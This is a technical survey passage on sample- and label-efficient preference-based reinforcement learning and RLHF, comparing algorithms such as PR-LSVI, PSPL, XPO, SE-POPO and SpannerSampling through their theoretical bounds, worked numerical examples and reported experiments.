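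The uncertainty about a pair is the length of a vector, and that length isn't a sum over steps. Suppose each of two steps can add 1 or −1 to a single feature, and the aim is to get as far from zero as possible. The best second action repeats the first, so choosing it requires knowing the first. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that maximising such a length over policies is NP-hard in general. Earlier work had shown that the problem is intractable even with few states and a fully known environment. Some other methods keep a list of all policies that could still be optimal, and that list can be exponentially long. The interface of Wang and colleagues avoids both problems when the states and actions can be listed, because the ordinary algorithm does the exploring.

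### Random rewards in place of confidence bounds

Wu and Sun designed PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomized least-squares value iteration) to run in polynomial time and limit both regret and the number of labels. They assume a *linear* Markov decision process, in which known features determine both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

In each round, the algorithm takes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward weights and adds Gaussian noise, with the most noise in the directions that past comparisons cover least. The noise occasionally makes an unexplored route look attractive, so the robot tries it, much as it would with a confidence bonus. Unlike the bonus, the noisy reward is still a sum over steps, so ordinary backward planning can handle it.

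The algorithm then plans backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action by least squares and adding noise again. These estimates can be far too large in rarely visited parts of the environment, so the algorithm replaces them there with the highest reward still obtainable.

Next, the algorithm runs the resulting policy once and the previous round's policy once. Two trajectories from the current policy would become nearly identical as the policy settled down, so comparing them would provide little information. The previous policy also doesn't depend on this round's noise, which the proof requires. Its regret is easy to count too, because each policy is used once as the new one and once as the old one.

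Finally, the algorithm draws pairs of random reward models and measures how much their estimates of the reward gap between the two trajectories differ on average. It requests a human comparison only if this average exceeds a threshold η. For a linear reward, this is another form of APPO's test, because the average difference is about 1.13 times the product of the noise level and the uncertainty about the pair. The random version also works for models without a matrix Σ. Wu and Sun use it in a second algorithm for nonlinear rewards, which draws whole models of the reward and the environment from a Bayesian posterior.

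With γ² = 1/κ + B², where B limits the length of the reward weights, their theorem for PR-LSVI bounds the regret over T rounds by about

ηT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

and the number of queries by about

d⁴γ⁴/η².

The last term of the regret bound doesn't grow with T, but with ten features and ten steps it is at least 10¹⁴. Two policies can lose at most 20 per round, so for about the first 5 trillion rounds the bound is higher than the most they could lose.

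Wu and Sun call the balance between regret and queries near-optimal, but it matches the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues only in its dependence on T. That lower bound comes from tasks with one step, so it can't show whether longer episodes require more labels. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H may be loose. It is certainly loose for queries, because applying the counting argument for APPO to this test gives about d²γ²/η², which is smaller than Wu and Sun's bound by a factor of d²γ².

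### Sending labels out in batches

PR-LSVI may need a person's answer before it can start the next round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the random rewards but collect many pairs of trajectories before asking anyone to compare them. They also drop the assumption of a linear environment and assume they have a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward.

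Their method collects pairs until labelling them all would multiply the determinant of Σ by a fixed factor. It then chooses among them by greedy D-optimal design, and may send the same pair to labellers more than once. It stops choosing once the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given. It can send out all the chosen comparisons at once, and it updates the reward model only after the labels come back.

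The number of batches grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With ten features, a million rounds, a doubling rule and feature differences of length at most 1, the bound is about 170 batches. For the 4,096 features of the LLaMA model, it is about 32,000, far more than the few deliveries in a typical labelling contract. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels in total, because the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues rules that out in the worst case for an algorithm with such low regret.

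For a simpler version that labels one pair per round, they prove that d³/(κε²) comparisons are enough for a final policy within ε of the best. REGIME's bound is d²/(κ²ε²). With ten features and total rewards that differ by at most 1, the new bound is about twice as large. If total rewards can differ by 10, it is about 2,200 times smaller. Randomisation adds a factor of d here, but the new bound has one less factor of 1/κ, which matters much more in long episodes.

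They tested the method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, with episodes of 150 steps and labels computed from the task's built-in reward. At most 150 comparisons, far fewer than any bound in this section, were enough to perform about as well as PPO trained on 4.9 million readings of the true reward. The version with D-optimal design needed the fewest comparisons and reached the highest reward.

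Saving labels probably required a lot more simulation. The preference learner ran 30 rounds with 30 PPO updates each, while the baseline used 50 updates in total. If every update used the same amount of simulated experience, the preference learner needed about 18 times as much as the baseline. That trade is worthwhile for a cart in a fast simulator but might not be for a physical robot.

### Starting from labels of uncertain quality

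Developers often have a set of old comparisons and a small budget for new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines old and new comparisons in an algorithm called PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning). The paper describes a rater by two numbers, which measure how consistently the rater picks the trajectory they consider better and how close the rater's own reward weights are to the true ones.

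PSPL uses the old comparisons, weighted by the rater's quality, to form a probability distribution over possible rewards and environments. In each new episode, it draws two possibilities from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, and runs both. The rater then chooses the better trajectory. The two policies tend to differ only where the old data leave the best action uncertain, so the new labels mostly address those uncertain cases. However, PSPL requires a label in every episode, even if the two policies are the same.

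According to the paper's theorem, the loss of the final policy shrinks like 1/√K with K new comparisons, and exponentially with the number of old ones. This can't hold in general, because in the paper's model the same rater answers the new questions, using the same mistaken weights. If that rater cares too much about speed and too little about spilled drinks, more answers only teach the robot the wrong preference more precisely. The bound also has no term for how much of the environment the old trajectories cover, although old comparisons can't reveal the value of places that no trajectory visited. In the formula as printed, a less knowledgeable rater is more reliable, presumably because of a sign error.

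The experiments support the idea better. With simulated raters on two small control tasks, the loss fell as the old dataset grew and as the rater became more consistent or more knowledgeable. PSPL also beat two earlier algorithms when given the wrong values for the rater's quality, though one of the two received no old data. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between generated images, PSPL reached higher rewards than the one earlier algorithm that could be run, but those rewards came from an estimated reward function.

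Agnihotri and colleagues can estimate from the data how consistent a rater is, but not how much the rater knows, because all the answers in one environment reflect a single set of mistaken weights. A developer would need labels from other people or an independent measure of success to discover this error.

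## Does seeking out new responses reduce the number of labels?

Passive online methods such as online DPO send labellers whatever the current policy writes, so if the policy almost never writes the best response, labellers may never see it. Several algorithms therefore push the policy towards responses with little data. Theory supports this exploration when the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy is poor, but when the penalty is strong, learning without deliberate exploration can work just as well.

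### A good response that the model almost never writes

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail on a problem with one prompt and two responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and a mediocre one with a reward of 0.5. The reference policy writes the good response with probability e^(−1/(8β)). Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT. With β = 0.01, the reference policy writes the good response about once in 270,000 samples.

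Online DPO starts from the reference policy, so nearly every pair it draws is two copies of the mediocre response. The DPO loss on such a pair is the same for every policy, so training on it doesn't move the policy from its starting point. After ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 at β = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the good response has never appeared. Until it does, the policy loses 0.375 per round compared with the optimal policy, which gives the good response almost every time. The number of rounds falls to about 260 at β = 0.02 and rises to 36 billion at β = 0.005.

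The number of rounds is half the coverage coefficient. If rewards differ by at most R, this coefficient can be as large as e^(R/β), so the number of labels online DPO needs can grow exponentially in R/β.

However, the example shows a shortage of good samples more than a shortage of labels. An algorithm that requested no labels for pairs of identical responses would still have to draw about 134,000 pairs, but it would need only about 70 labels to show that the good response is better. Real mediocre responses differ in wording, so the algorithm would need a test like APPO's to recognise pairs whose labels would add no information. That test has no exact version for large networks, and the algorithms in this section request a label in every round.

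### Building optimism into the loss

APPO tries responses that might be excellent because it adds uncertainty to each estimated gap. Theorists call this principle *optimism*, but APPO's version of it takes a matrix Σ and a search over all responses. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, XPO, needs neither. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and get a label.
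2. Train the policy to minimise the DPO loss plus α times the sum of log π(y) over all the reference responses y drawn so far.

The added term favours policies that make typical reference responses less likely. This amounts to optimism because a policy's probabilities imply rewards under DPO. If a policy rarely gives the ordinary response, its implied rewards must include something much better. Suppose we shift the rewards so that the reference policy earns zero on average. The highest value of reward minus KL penalty that the policy's implied rewards promise is then

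−β · (average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over reference responses).

In the South African example with β = 0.25, this is 0.36 for the policy that names Ramaphosa 86% of the time and zero for the reference policy. XPO favours the first policy unless the labels are evidence against it.

In the two-response problem, Xie and colleagues allow only two candidate policies, the reference and the optimal. The first label is almost certainly useless, but the added term then breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy, and the second round compares the good response with the mediocre one. With more candidates, XPO may have to try many bad responses. Its guarantee therefore depends on *coverability*, which is like the coverage coefficient but measures every candidate policy against the best possible sampling distribution instead of the reference policy. In the example, coverability is at most 2, while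 the coverage coefficient is about 270,000.

For a linear model with d features, the guarantee works out at about

R² · e^(4R) · d²/ε²

labels for a loss of ε, without constants and logarithms. With ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 546,000. The formula doesn't contain 1/β, so it holds even when the KL penalty is negligible. But it assumes that the developer can solve the nonconvex problem in the second step, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as β shrinks. It becomes convex once β is about as large as R, which is also where exploration matters least.

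Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of labels from a preference model. XPO scored 29.4 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, against 27.3 and 24.9 for plain DPO, the same procedure without the added term. Both gaps are smaller than the three to four points by which they warn repeated runs can differ. The experiment also departed from the theorem, because both responses in each pair came from the current policy and α was zero in the last round. XPO roughly matched an earlier model whose developers had generated four times as many responses, but plain DPO also beat that model on Arena-Hard, so the added term can't explain all of the saving.

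At about the same time, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derived nearly the same term in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO). VPO replaces the reference policy in XPO's added term with a *calibration policy* that the developer chooses, and it draws both responses from the current policy. For offline data, reversing the term's sign makes the method pessimistic instead of optimistic. This pulls the policy towards the calibration policy without the matrix that Zhu and colleagues' method needs. According to Xie and colleagues, the bound in VPO's guarantee still grows exponentially as β shrinks.

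*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) uses information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward a choice is likely to lose against the information its outcome should provide, usually measured as mutual information, as in the disagreement rule for fixed pools. This gives the learner a reason to avoid comparisons between identical responses and comparisons with an obvious winner, whereas an optimistic learner tries any response that might be excellent, even if the comparison will teach it little. But an information-directed learner has to maintain a probability distribution over possible rewards, which is hard to do for a large network.

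### What should a new response compete against?

XPO compares each new response with one from the reference policy. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wastes labels once the policy has improved. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two new responses have rewards of 8 and 10, so they beat it 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. Telling the new responses apart by these win rates takes about 36,000 comparisons, whereas comparing them with each other takes about seven.

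Li and Yan turn this into a lower bound for the way XPO draws its pairs. In their problem, three responses have rewards 0, R and R − 2, and the reference policy nearly always produces the one with reward 0. As long as the other two win every comparison with it, the labels don't show which of them is better, and optimism gives both the highest possible reward. The policy then splits evenly between them, which loses about 1 unit of reward per round when β is small. If the two good responses are rare enough under the reference policy, this can last for e^R/2 rounds, or about 11,000 with R = 10. The proof guarantees only a 1 in 64 chance of this failure, but it shows that some exponential dependence on R comes from the sampling method itself, whereas much of the dependence on κ for random comparisons came from the proof.

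VPO has the opposite problem. Li and Yan give an example with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, in which the reference policy writes each response a third of the time and the calibration policy favours the best one. With probability 44%, the first pair leaves out the best response. VPO then has no data comparing the best response with the other two, so its optimistic estimates rate those two far higher and it almost stops writing the best one. It keeps comparing the two poor responses, which never corrects the estimates. With probability at least 16%, this continues for ½e^(R/β) rounds, with a loss of at least 0.5 in each, where R here is the largest reward the algorithm allows.

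In this example, optimism causes the failure. More than half of the pairs drawn from the reference policy would have included the best response. But the proof requires a calibration policy that gives the best response more than half the time, so it doesn't cover a developer who calibrates to the reference policy here.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into about R intervals. During each interval, the second response comes from a fixed opponent policy, and the policy learned in that interval becomes the next opponent. The optimistic term concerns the chance of beating this opponent instead of the reward. If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy nearly always beats it. A learner that wins even 73% of the time has gained 1 in reward, so after about R intervals the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative. SE-POPO needs about R⁷ ·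 d²/ε² labels if the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions is about d. The table leaves out the common factor d²/ε², constants and logarithms.

| Largest reward difference, R | XPO, R²e^(4R) | SE-POPO, R⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 |
| 4 | 140 million | 16,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10 million |

The comparison favours SE-POPO somewhat unfairly. Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of winning is linear in d known features, while XPO's formula assumes that the reward is. The logistic function that converts rewards to win probabilities is nonlinear, so a reward that is linear in ten features generally doesn't give win probabilities that are linear in ten features. A more general version of Chen and colleagues' theorem replaces d with a broader measure of complexity, which could grow with R.

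In their experiment, a reward model labelled three rounds of responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and also judged the results. On new prompts, the final win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. DPO gained 5.8 points in its third round, so at that pace it would match SE-POPO's final win rate after about a sixth of another round. SE-POPO would therefore save roughly 5% of the labels, which is far from an exponential saving. The argument about opponents has better support from a separate test, in which DPO's average reward improved much less when the second response came from the initial policy than when both came from the latest policy.

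Li and Yan compare each policy with the one from the previous round, as Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI does, and also use the latest policy for calibration. Their regret over T rounds grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which corresponds to about 1/ε^(2+β) labels. At β = 0.02, this is almost the usual 1/ε². All other factors are polynomial. But the theorem covers only one prompt with a list of possible responses, and the bound grows at least with the square of the length of that list, which is enormous for a language model.

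### When a strong KL penalty makes exploring unnecessary

So far, a KL penalty has only limited how far the policy should move. It also makes small errors in the reward model much cheaper. Without the penalty, the policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and if each estimate can be off by 0.1, its choice can be worse than the best one by 0.2. With the penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly away from their optimum, and near an optimum the loss grows with the square of the shift. It is roughly

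(variance of the reward error) / (2β),

taken over the responses that the policy writes. In the South African example with β = 0.25, misjudging the gap by 0.1 loses between 0.002 and 0.003, and misjudging it by 0.2 loses between 0.006 and 0.014.

The squared error shrinks like 1/n with n labels, so the loss does too. The number of labels needed then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Earlier algorithms with this faster rate used optimism or pessimism, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that neither is necessary. Their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, and uses the best policy for the unadjusted estimate. This is essentially XPO with α set to zero.

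The proof relies on the penalty to limit how far an optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy that could be optimal makes a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. The reference policy therefore also produces any response a good policy would write, at worst e^(1/β) times less often. Labels on reference responses cover these without deliberate exploration, and the bound on regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

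The drawback is the factor e^(1/β) in the bound. The next table compares this bound with XPO's for ten features, a loss of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, again without constants and logarithms.

| β | Greedy sampling, d²e^(1/β)/ε | XPO, e⁴d²/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 546,000 |
| 0.25 | 55,000 | 546,000 |
| 0.1 | 22 million | 546,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 546,000 |

The two formulas cross at a β of about 0.16. Lowering the target ε favours greedy sampling, but the crossing point moves slowly and is still 0.09 at a target of 0.001. Wu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the failure that Xie and colleagues constructed, because that failure lasts for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, well within the period in which the greedy bound gives no guarantee.

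Wu and colleagues' simulations don't settle whether seeking out new responses reduces the number of labels for language models. They used β = 1, six possible responses and simulated labels. Greedy sampling did about as well as two optimistic versions, with slightly higher regret, but at β = 1 the factor e^(1/β) is only 2.7. Li and Yan report values of β for InstructGPT that are 50 to 100 times smaller, which makes the factor much larger.

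Exploration is worthwhile when β is small and the reference policy almost never writes the responses that people would like best. A small β alone is not enough, because e^(1/β) is a worst case. If the reference policy already writes a good response once in a hundred samples, no policy can make that response more than a hundred times more likely, whatever β is, and passive sampling will soon find it. The best responses are more likely to be very rare when the task is a new proof or an unusual solution to a programming problem than when it is a polite reply, since developers have usually fine-tuned the reference policy on good examples of ordinary replies.

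Li and Yan's guarantee avoids the exponential factors but needs about 1/ε^(2+β) labels, so it gets worse as the penalty grows, while the greedy guarantee gets better. They conjecture that no algorithm can remove the exponential factors without slowing the rate. If they are right, a developer with a weak penalty can't have both a manageable constant and the 1/ε rate.

### Starting from someone else's reward model

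Another way to reach good responses early is to use an existing reward model, perhaps one trained for another language or a related task. It may not match what the labellers want, and nobody knows in advance how far off it is. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has several such models and uses human labels to find out which ones help.

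They first prove that, under a KL penalty, a policy with a high value also covers the optimal policy. Measure coverage by the average, over the optimal policy's responses, of how much likelier the optimal policy makes them than the other policy does. This average is at most about

1 + e^(2R/β) · (loss of the other policy) / β.

The learner can estimate the value of the policy that each reward model leads to, then collect new responses from the policy with the highest estimate. This would be unsafe without a penalty, because a policy that always gives the second-best response loses little value but never produces the best one.

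The constant is again exponential in R/β. In the South African example with β = 0.25, the reference policy's average coverage is 7.4, but the formula gives about 4,300. The formula guarantees an average coverage of 2 only if the policy loses less than 0.0001. High value is a sensible criterion for choosing between reward models, but the theorem is too loose to show that a policy with a moderate loss covers the best responses well.

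Their algorithm also regularly trains its own policy on all the labels collected so far, using a pessimistic offline method, and treats the result like one more borrowed policy. Eventually the algorithm's regret grows like √T, with no factor for the number of possible responses and only a logarithmic one for the size of the policy class. But when their bound is combined with XPO's, the exponential term fades only after billions of rounds, even at β = 0.25 with R = 1. The practical benefit would have to come earlier, from a borrowed model that is already good. For language models, Huang and colleagues replace the value estimates with win rates against the policy being trained, which are easier to measure. They tested this version on summarisation with T5, a small language model.

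In the two-response problem from the start of this section, a borrowed model would solve the sampling problem just by ranking the good response first. Its policy would generate that response in the first round, and about 70 human labels would confirm the ranking. If every borrowed model ranked the good response last, human labels would show only that their policies were no better than the reference policy, and the learner would still have to explore on its own.

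## Is there a provable price in computation for saving labels?

Online DPO is easy to run but can need a great many labels, while XPO needs far fewer but has to solve a nonconvex problem. Foster and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can avoid both problems. They proved that when good responses are rare, every algorithm has to draw many samples from the model. Most of those samples don't need labels, however, and their own algorithm uses few. Methods like XPO, which change only the training objective, do face a provable conflict between labels and computation.

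### Counting labels and samples separately

The theory mainly measures the number of labels and the number of responses the algorithm draws from the model. A label here is a numerical score for one response, not a comparison. It could come from a person or from a program such as a proof checker. The results are all theorems, so no labels were collected.

To count samples, Foster and colleagues treat the model as a *sampling oracle*, a black box that returns one response per request. With the *weak oracle*, the algorithm names a prompt and receives a response from the reference policy, together with the response's features. With the *strong oracle*, it also names reward weights θ and receives a response from the policy

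π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(θ·φ(y)/β),

where φ(y) is the response's feature vector. This is the best policy under the KL penalty if θ are the true weights. Policies of this form are called *linear softmax policies*, and they describe a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

In both cases, the algorithm learns a response's features only by drawing that response. This excludes methods such as APPO, which search through all possible responses for the most promising one. Online DPO fits the framework because it makes two requests to the strong oracle in each round and labels both responses, so its two counts are equal.

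### A response that every algorithm has to stumble on

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the coverage coefficient can be as large as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Foster and colleagues prove that a large coverage coefficient can force any algorithm to draw many samples.

Their theorem covers problems with Y possible responses, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, and a coverage coefficient of at most C. Consider any algorithm that, on all such problems, gets within 0.25 of the best KL-penalised reward at least 75% of the time. It must either request at least Y/8 labels or, up to a constant factor, draw at least

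min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C }

samples, even with the strong oracle. The first option amounts to guessing responses blindly, which is hopeless for a language model because Y is astronomically large.

The proof uses a single prompt with Y possible responses. One of them, unknown to the algorithm, has a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The reference policy nearly always gives the same zero-reward response and gives the good one with only a small probability. The good response's feature vector equals the true weights, and every other response has a feature vector of zero. Until the algorithm encounters the good response, it sees only zeros, which contain no information about the true weights.

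The algorithm can keep drawing from the reference policy until the good response appears. With the strong oracle, it can also try to guess weights that make the response more likely. The right weights would multiply the response's odds by 22,000, but with 1,000 features there are far too many directions to search. A random direction typically overlaps with the right one by only about 0.03, which multiplies the odds by less than 1.4. The chance of an overlap above β = 0.1 is at most e^(−5), or 1 in 148, and an overlap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

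For β = 0.1, the theorem therefore gives about 148 samples rather than 22,000, because of the KL penalty. The penalty for making a rare response almost certain is about β times the logarithm of its rarity. If the reference policy gives the response once in 148 draws, this penalty is 0.5, and the optimal policy still gains 0.5. If it gives the response once in 22,000 draws, the penalty cancels nearly the whole reward, and a policy that never finds the response loses only 0.07. Rarer responses matter more under a stricter target, so an algorithm may need on the order of 3,000 samples to get within 0.2 of the best value in the same construction.

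The first term in the minimum weakens the theorem until d reaches 1/β³, which is 1,000 features for β = 0.1 and 125,000 for β = 0.02, a value reported for InstructGPT. With β = 0.02 and the 4,096 features of the LLaMA model, the first term is 2.3, so the bound is nearly trivial for algorithms with the strong oracle. An algorithm with only the weak oracle can't search over weights, so the same argument applies to it with any number of features. At β = 0.02, its lower bound is e²⁵, or about 70 billion samples.

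This theorem doesn't show that saving labels requires extra computation. An algorithm that labels every response has to draw just as many samples, because it can't label the good response before drawing it. In the construction, two labels are enough if rewards are noiseless.

### SpannerSampling

The algorithm of Foster and colleagues, SpannerSampling, uses the design matrix Σ to skip uninformative responses and needs only the weak oracle. It works as follows:

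1. For each of many prompts, draw pairs of responses from the reference policy. At the first pair whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold ν, request both rewards, add zzᵀ to Σ, and move on to the next prompt. If no pair passes the test after a set number of draws, move on without a label.
2. Fit the reward weights to all the rewards collected so far.
3. Take a new prompt and draw one response from the reference policy. Estimate how much better every other response would be, but set this gap to zero wherever the uncertainty about the pair exceeds ν.
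4. Draw a second response from the policy that these gaps imply, request both rewards, and return to step 2.

The first step produces a small set of informative pairs, called a *spanner*. It uses the same threshold test as APPO, so the same argument limits the number of labelled pairs to about d/ν², however many pairs the algorithm draws. The algorithm can therefore keep drawing until it finds rare kinds of response.

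The required number of draws depends on the coverage coefficient C. If the algorithm draws n pairs for a prompt and none is uncertain, then uncertain pairs probably make up at most about 1/n of the pairs the reference policy produces. The optimal policy is at most C times as likely as the reference policy to produce any given response, so uncertain pairs make up at most about C/n of the pairs that matter for the optimal policy. When n is well above C, the spanner covers nearly everything the optimal policy would write.

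In its third step, SpannerSampling sets uncertain gaps to zero, which leaves an uncertain response as likely relative to the others as the reference policy made it. APPO's optimism would instead raise the estimate for that response, and the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues would lower it. In the earlier example, a single lucky win put a response's estimated reward 4 above the best. With β = 0.25, an ordinary policy would multiply that response's odds by e¹⁶, or nearly 9 million, while SpannerSampling would leave them unchanged.

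This keeps the computation in the fourth step manageable, because the algorithm uses *rejection sampling* instead of training a new model to draw from. It draws responses from the reference policy and throws most of them away. In the South African example with β = 0.25, the reference policy names Ramaphosa 10% of the time. Keeping every Ramaphosa response and 1.8% of the Zuma responses leaves a mixture in which 86% name Ramaphosa, the same share as under the optimal policy. Keeping one response takes 8.6 draws on average, which equals the coverage coefficient. If the policy could multiply some response's odds by 9 million, rejection sampling could need millions of draws for each response it keeps. The threshold ν is low enough that errors in the remaining gaps change the odds by at most a small constant factor, so the number of draws stays proportional to C.

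### Which factor multiplies what

Leaving out constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling gets within ε of the best KL-penalised reward with about

R²d² / (β · min{ε, β}) labels and C · (R²/β²) · (labels)² samples,

where R is again the largest reward difference. The number of features multiplies the labels, and through them the samples. The coverage coefficient C multiplies only the samples. The table uses ten features, R = 1, and both β and ε equal to 0.1.

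| Coverage coefficient, C | Labels | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10¹¹ |
| 148 | 10,000 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 22,000 | 10,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The sample counts match the lower bound in their dependence on C, but the remaining factor in the example is 10 billion. Nearly all of it comes from the first step, where the theorem uses about a million prompts and, for C = 22,000, up to 220 million pairs per prompt. Foster and colleagues leave open whether this factor can be reduced, so it isn't known whether an algorithm that saves labels in this way has to draw many more samples than one that doesn't.

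SpannerSampling's label count is good only if the KL penalty isn't too weak. With numerical rewards, XPO's bound is about d²/ε² labels, which is also 10,000 in the example. For a stricter target of ε = 0.01, SpannerSampling needs 100,000 labels and XPO needs a million. But with a weak penalty of β = 0.02 and a target of ε = 0.1, SpannerSampling needs 250,000 labels and XPO still needs only 10,000. This is because SpannerSampling's first phase has to estimate gaps to within about β, whatever the target is.

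The algorithm also needs the value of C in advance to set up the rejection sampling. A developer who doesn't know it can use the upper limit e^(R/β), but the algorithm then does as much sampling as the worst case requires. The finished policy is a sampling procedure instead of a newly trained model, so each response to a user also takes on the order of C draws. With the constants in the published algorithm, C = 148, and 10,000 rounds of exploration, one response can take about 740,000 draws. Training a model to imitate the output would avoid this, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

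### Why a better training objective isn't enough

Most developers would rather change the training loss than draw thousands of responses and discard them. XPO changes the loss by adding one term to the DPO loss. The normalising sum over all responses cancels in the DPO loss but remains in the added term. That term is concave, which makes minimising the loss a nonconvex problem.

Foster and colleagues prove that no better choice of loss can solve this problem in general. They call an algorithm *proper* if every response it labels is a fresh draw from some linear softmax policy. A method is therefore proper if it chooses its exploring policy by minimising a loss over such policies and then labels responses sampled from that policy. The final policy can have any form.

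According to their theorem, no proper algorithm can achieve both of the following on all problems with R = 1:

- a number of labels that is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε;
- a running time and a number of samples that are polynomial in d, e^(1/β) and 1/ε.

SpannerSampling is efficient in both labels and computation, but it isn't proper, and no proper algorithm can achieve both. Online DPO is proper and computationally efficient, but the number of labels it needs can grow with the coverage coefficient. XPO is proper and label-efficient, so it can't be computationally efficient. Among proper algorithms, then, saving labels provably requires more computation.

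The theorem assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that no algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists use it widely.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle called Max-*k*-DNF as an exploration problem. In the puzzle, each variable must be set to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true, B is false and C is true". Each clause becomes a possible response, and the hidden reward weights encode the best assignment. Another response, the null response, carries no information about the rewards. Every linear softmax policy gives the null response almost every time, unless its weights already satisfy a large share of the clauses. A proper algorithm would therefore have to solve the puzzle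 before it could obtain informative labels, and even an approximate solution is hard to compute.

The theorem doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because the algorithm can draw from the reference policy many times, skip the null responses and label only the others. Skipping responses makes it improper. In its first phase, it draws from an ordinary policy and differs from a proper algorithm only in deciding after the draw which responses to label. The theorem also doesn't cover a developer who trains with an ordinary loss but generates many candidates and labels only the informative ones. And because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't rule out that gradient descent on XPO's loss works well on real language models.

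### Exploring token by token

So far, each sample has been a complete response. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Foster and colleagues use this in their last theorem to reduce the number of samples.

Suppose the best response has 14 tokens, and at each position the optimal policy makes the right token twice as likely as the reference policy does. The whole response is then 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times more likely, so finding it by drawing complete responses takes about 16,000 samples. If the algorithm could check after each token whether the response was right so far, it would need only about two draws per position, or 28 in all. The relevant quantity is then the *token-level* coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy makes any single next token more likely, which is 2 in this example.

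The labels still apply only to complete responses, so the algorithm has to learn how promising a partial response is. MultiTurnSpannerSampling starts at the last position and works backwards. At each position it collects a small set of informative partial responses and fits a policy for the next token, using the policies already fitted for later positions. It has to restart generation from earlier partial responses, which is easy for a language model but usually impossible for a robot. The number of labels is polynomial in the number of features, the response length and 1/ε, and the number of samples is polynomial in these and the token-level coefficient. The vocabulary can be any size, so a "token" could be a longer unit, such as one lemma of a proof.

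This result also assumes that the optimal policy is a linear softmax policy at every position. A linear reward for complete responses doesn't guarantee this, because the right probability for the next token depends on how good all the possible continuations are, and that is generally not a linear function of the features. The bound's other factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept.

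Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers algorithms that can draw next tokens from a base model after any partial response and query a reward model about partial responses. In the worst case, the number of samples they need still grows exponentially with response length, even when the reward model is approximately right. To avoid this growth, the scores for partial responses must be accurate or have some simple structure that an algorithm can learn.

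### How far the results carry over

A real language model changes all its layers during training, so the features change too. Foster and colleagues regard extending their algorithms to such models as perhaps the most important open question. Their idea of using computation to find representative responses before asking for labels doesn't depend on linearity, but the test based on Σ does. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies a similar measure of uncertainty to real models by using their hidden states as features, both when generating responses and during reinforcement learning. This makes the test practical, but the guarantee doesn't carry over.

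The lower bound for the strong oracle also depends on what the oracle reveals. Real language models provide the probability of each response they write, but the framework leaves these probabilities out. Foster and colleagues note that including them could make lower bounds harder to prove. In their own hidden-response problem, exact probabilities would reveal the hidden response. The probability of the useless answer falls slightly whenever the chosen weights point towards the good response, so an algorithm could find the true weights in about d + 1 requests by trying each of the d directions once. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, that is about 125,000 requests instead of 70 billion. A different construction might restore the bound. An algorithm limited to the reference policy can't use this shortcut, because it can't choose the weights.

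To learn from human comparisons instead of numerical scores, SpannerSampling only has to replace least squares with logistic regression. The number of labels then grows by a factor exponential in R, which comes from the same proof step that produces the factor e^(4R) in XPO's bound. If the factor is the same here, the 10,000 labels in the example become about 546,000 comparisons. With R = 10, the factor would exceed 10¹⁷. SE-POPO avoids such a factor by changing the opponent, but SpannerSampling has no equivalent method.

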